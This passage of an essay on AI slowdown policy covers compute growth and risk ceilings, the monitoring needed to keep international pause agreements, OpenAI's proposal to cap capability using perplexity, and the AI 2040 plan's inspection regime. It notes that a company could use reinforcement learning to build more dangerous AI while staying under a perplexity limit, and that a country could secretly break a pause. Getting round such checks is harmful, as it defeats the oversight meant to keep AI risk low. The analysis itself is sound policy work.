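This growth can also make a slowdown safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator that wants to keep the monthly risk near 1% without delaying development by more than a year. Without new safety knowledge, the final model in the example would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so researchers would have to halve the danger nearly six times. Even with all compute devoted to safety, this would take about 17 months.

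At full speed, development takes 18 months, and the regulator allows 12 more. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy could keep risk low within that limit. Nobody has measured this productivity, so a government can't guarantee both low risk and a short delay.

Doing safety research first and then repeating the development that would otherwise have happened comes close to the best possible policy. After a year, the company has four times as much compute, so it can follow its original research path with one-eighth of its chips instead of half and put the rest into safety. In the most demanding case in which this policy still works, it cuts the risk from 75% to 8%. But customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services and get nothing for the first two years, which few companies could survive without outside money. If safety research is as productive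 as Gan assumes, the version with the smallest loss reduces that value by only about 4%.

Growing compute also makes agreements between countries harder to keep. The longer a pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly breaks it can advance, and the less time the other side has to respond. Both countries then need more monitoring to deter cheating, until the monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from working at all.

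The same growth would create a compute overhang, so a pause could turn a steady path into a fast one unless people used the time to make AI safer.

### Could companies agree on a limit to AI's intelligence?

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote that companies should keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Downes (2026) commented in *People must remain in control of the future* that this was a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

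That seems too harsh, because a limit that moves only after a company has demonstrated adequate safeguards could still delay a dangerous model. But the proposal depends on who judges the safeguards and on how companies measure intelligence. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. If *p* is always 1 in 10, the model's perplexity is 10. If *p* is always 1 in 5, its perplexity is 5, and lower is better.

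Perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text, though. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a company could build more dangerous AI while staying within the limit.

Perplexity might track progress reasonably well if companies improved AI mainly by training larger models on more text. It would probably fail on the new-paradigm path, because a system that learned by acting in the world might predict text badly and still outperform every existing model at running a business or planning an attack. A combination of measures, including private tests of dangerous abilities, would be harder to manipulate and less dependent on one method.

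### Does AI 2040 assume a fast takeoff?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed plan for a long slowdown. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries.

In the scenario, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029. AI continues to improve until it matches top human experts in 2035, and development then pauses for five years. Inspectors count chips and check data centres, and companies train models only at sites inspectors can see. If the deal collapses, the two countries destroy the data centres built since it began, so neither can use the extra compute to race ahead. If both sides believed that threat, it would largely answer Gan's worry about growing compute. Without it, the worry would remain,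 and five years is far longer than the 19 to 32 months in Gan's examples.

A consultant to the AI Futures Project argued, in a critique written for the plan's launch, that the plan accepts the idea of a sharp takeoff too readily. AI's test scores have risen much faster than its effects on the world, and the critic wants anyone who predicts a sudden leap in power to explain why the next decade will be different. The critic instead expects the AI industry to gain power gradually, so that in 10 to 20 years control over AI will matter about as much as control over the American or Chinese military does today.

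Kokotajlo replied that AI already speeds up AI research, and that this is probably the most important effect. He also noted that AI companies' revenue had grown faster than *AI 2027* predicted.

The plan depends less on a fast takeoff than the critique suggests. On the steady path, AI would match people at all cognitive work around 2035 anyway, so the deal would hardly slow progress before then. Early on, it would require inspections and diplomatic effort, and would expose commercial secrets. The five-year pause would be expensive, but people could decide on it later, when they knew more.

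A new paradigm is a bigger problem for the plan. Inspectors can watch large data centres, but if a new method needed only a few chips, someone could use it outside them. The critic's suggestion to remove every date after the deal would make the plan more robust, because development could then resume when safety research had succeeded, however long that took.

### What does acting too early cost?

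In a discussion with Kokotajlo hosted by Patel, Erdil argued that it is too early to pause. If a software intelligence explosion in the next three years is as unlikely as Erdil thinks, a pause now would probably come years before the most dangerous period. Another argument in the discussion was that people still wouldn't understand what was at stake.

Early pacing might also use up the lead over China before the lead is needed. The AI Futures Project accepts this possibility but thinks pacing could instead help preserve it. If American companies have poor security, racing ahead gives China better models to steal, and slowing down would allow time to protect them.

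If progress turned out to be slow, the harm from an early pause would be mostly the benefits people missed. In Epoch AI's scenario, AI raises growth in rich countries from about 2% to 4% a year around 2030. If a pause delayed that by one year, output would be about 2% lower than without the pause until the economy caught up. New medicines would also arrive later, and some people would die waiting for them.

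Regulation also has less visible drawbacks. Sarma and colleagues note that large companies can afford compliance more easily than start-ups, so premature rules may concentrate power in the companies they are meant to restrain. Such rules might also discourage open research and make it harder to use AI for defence. And anyone can justify almost unlimited precautions by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe.

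If a government imposed a strict pause in 2027 because superintelligence seemed imminent, and AI still couldn't do ordinary office work in 2030, voters might reject the next warning even if it was better founded.

Waiting for certainty is risky. The AI Futures Project warns that by the time everyone agrees AI can automate all coding, it may already have passed more dangerous milestones. Governments might also change their minds about acting.

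There is a strong argument for starting with measures that are easy to reverse. The AI Futures Project suggests a trial in which companies use 5–20% of their compute for published safety research. At 5%, the loss would be small even if progress proved slow, and regulators would learn how to check what companies do with their chips. A full pause needs much stronger evidence, but a government that has never inspected a data centre may be unable to enforce a pause when that evidence arrives.
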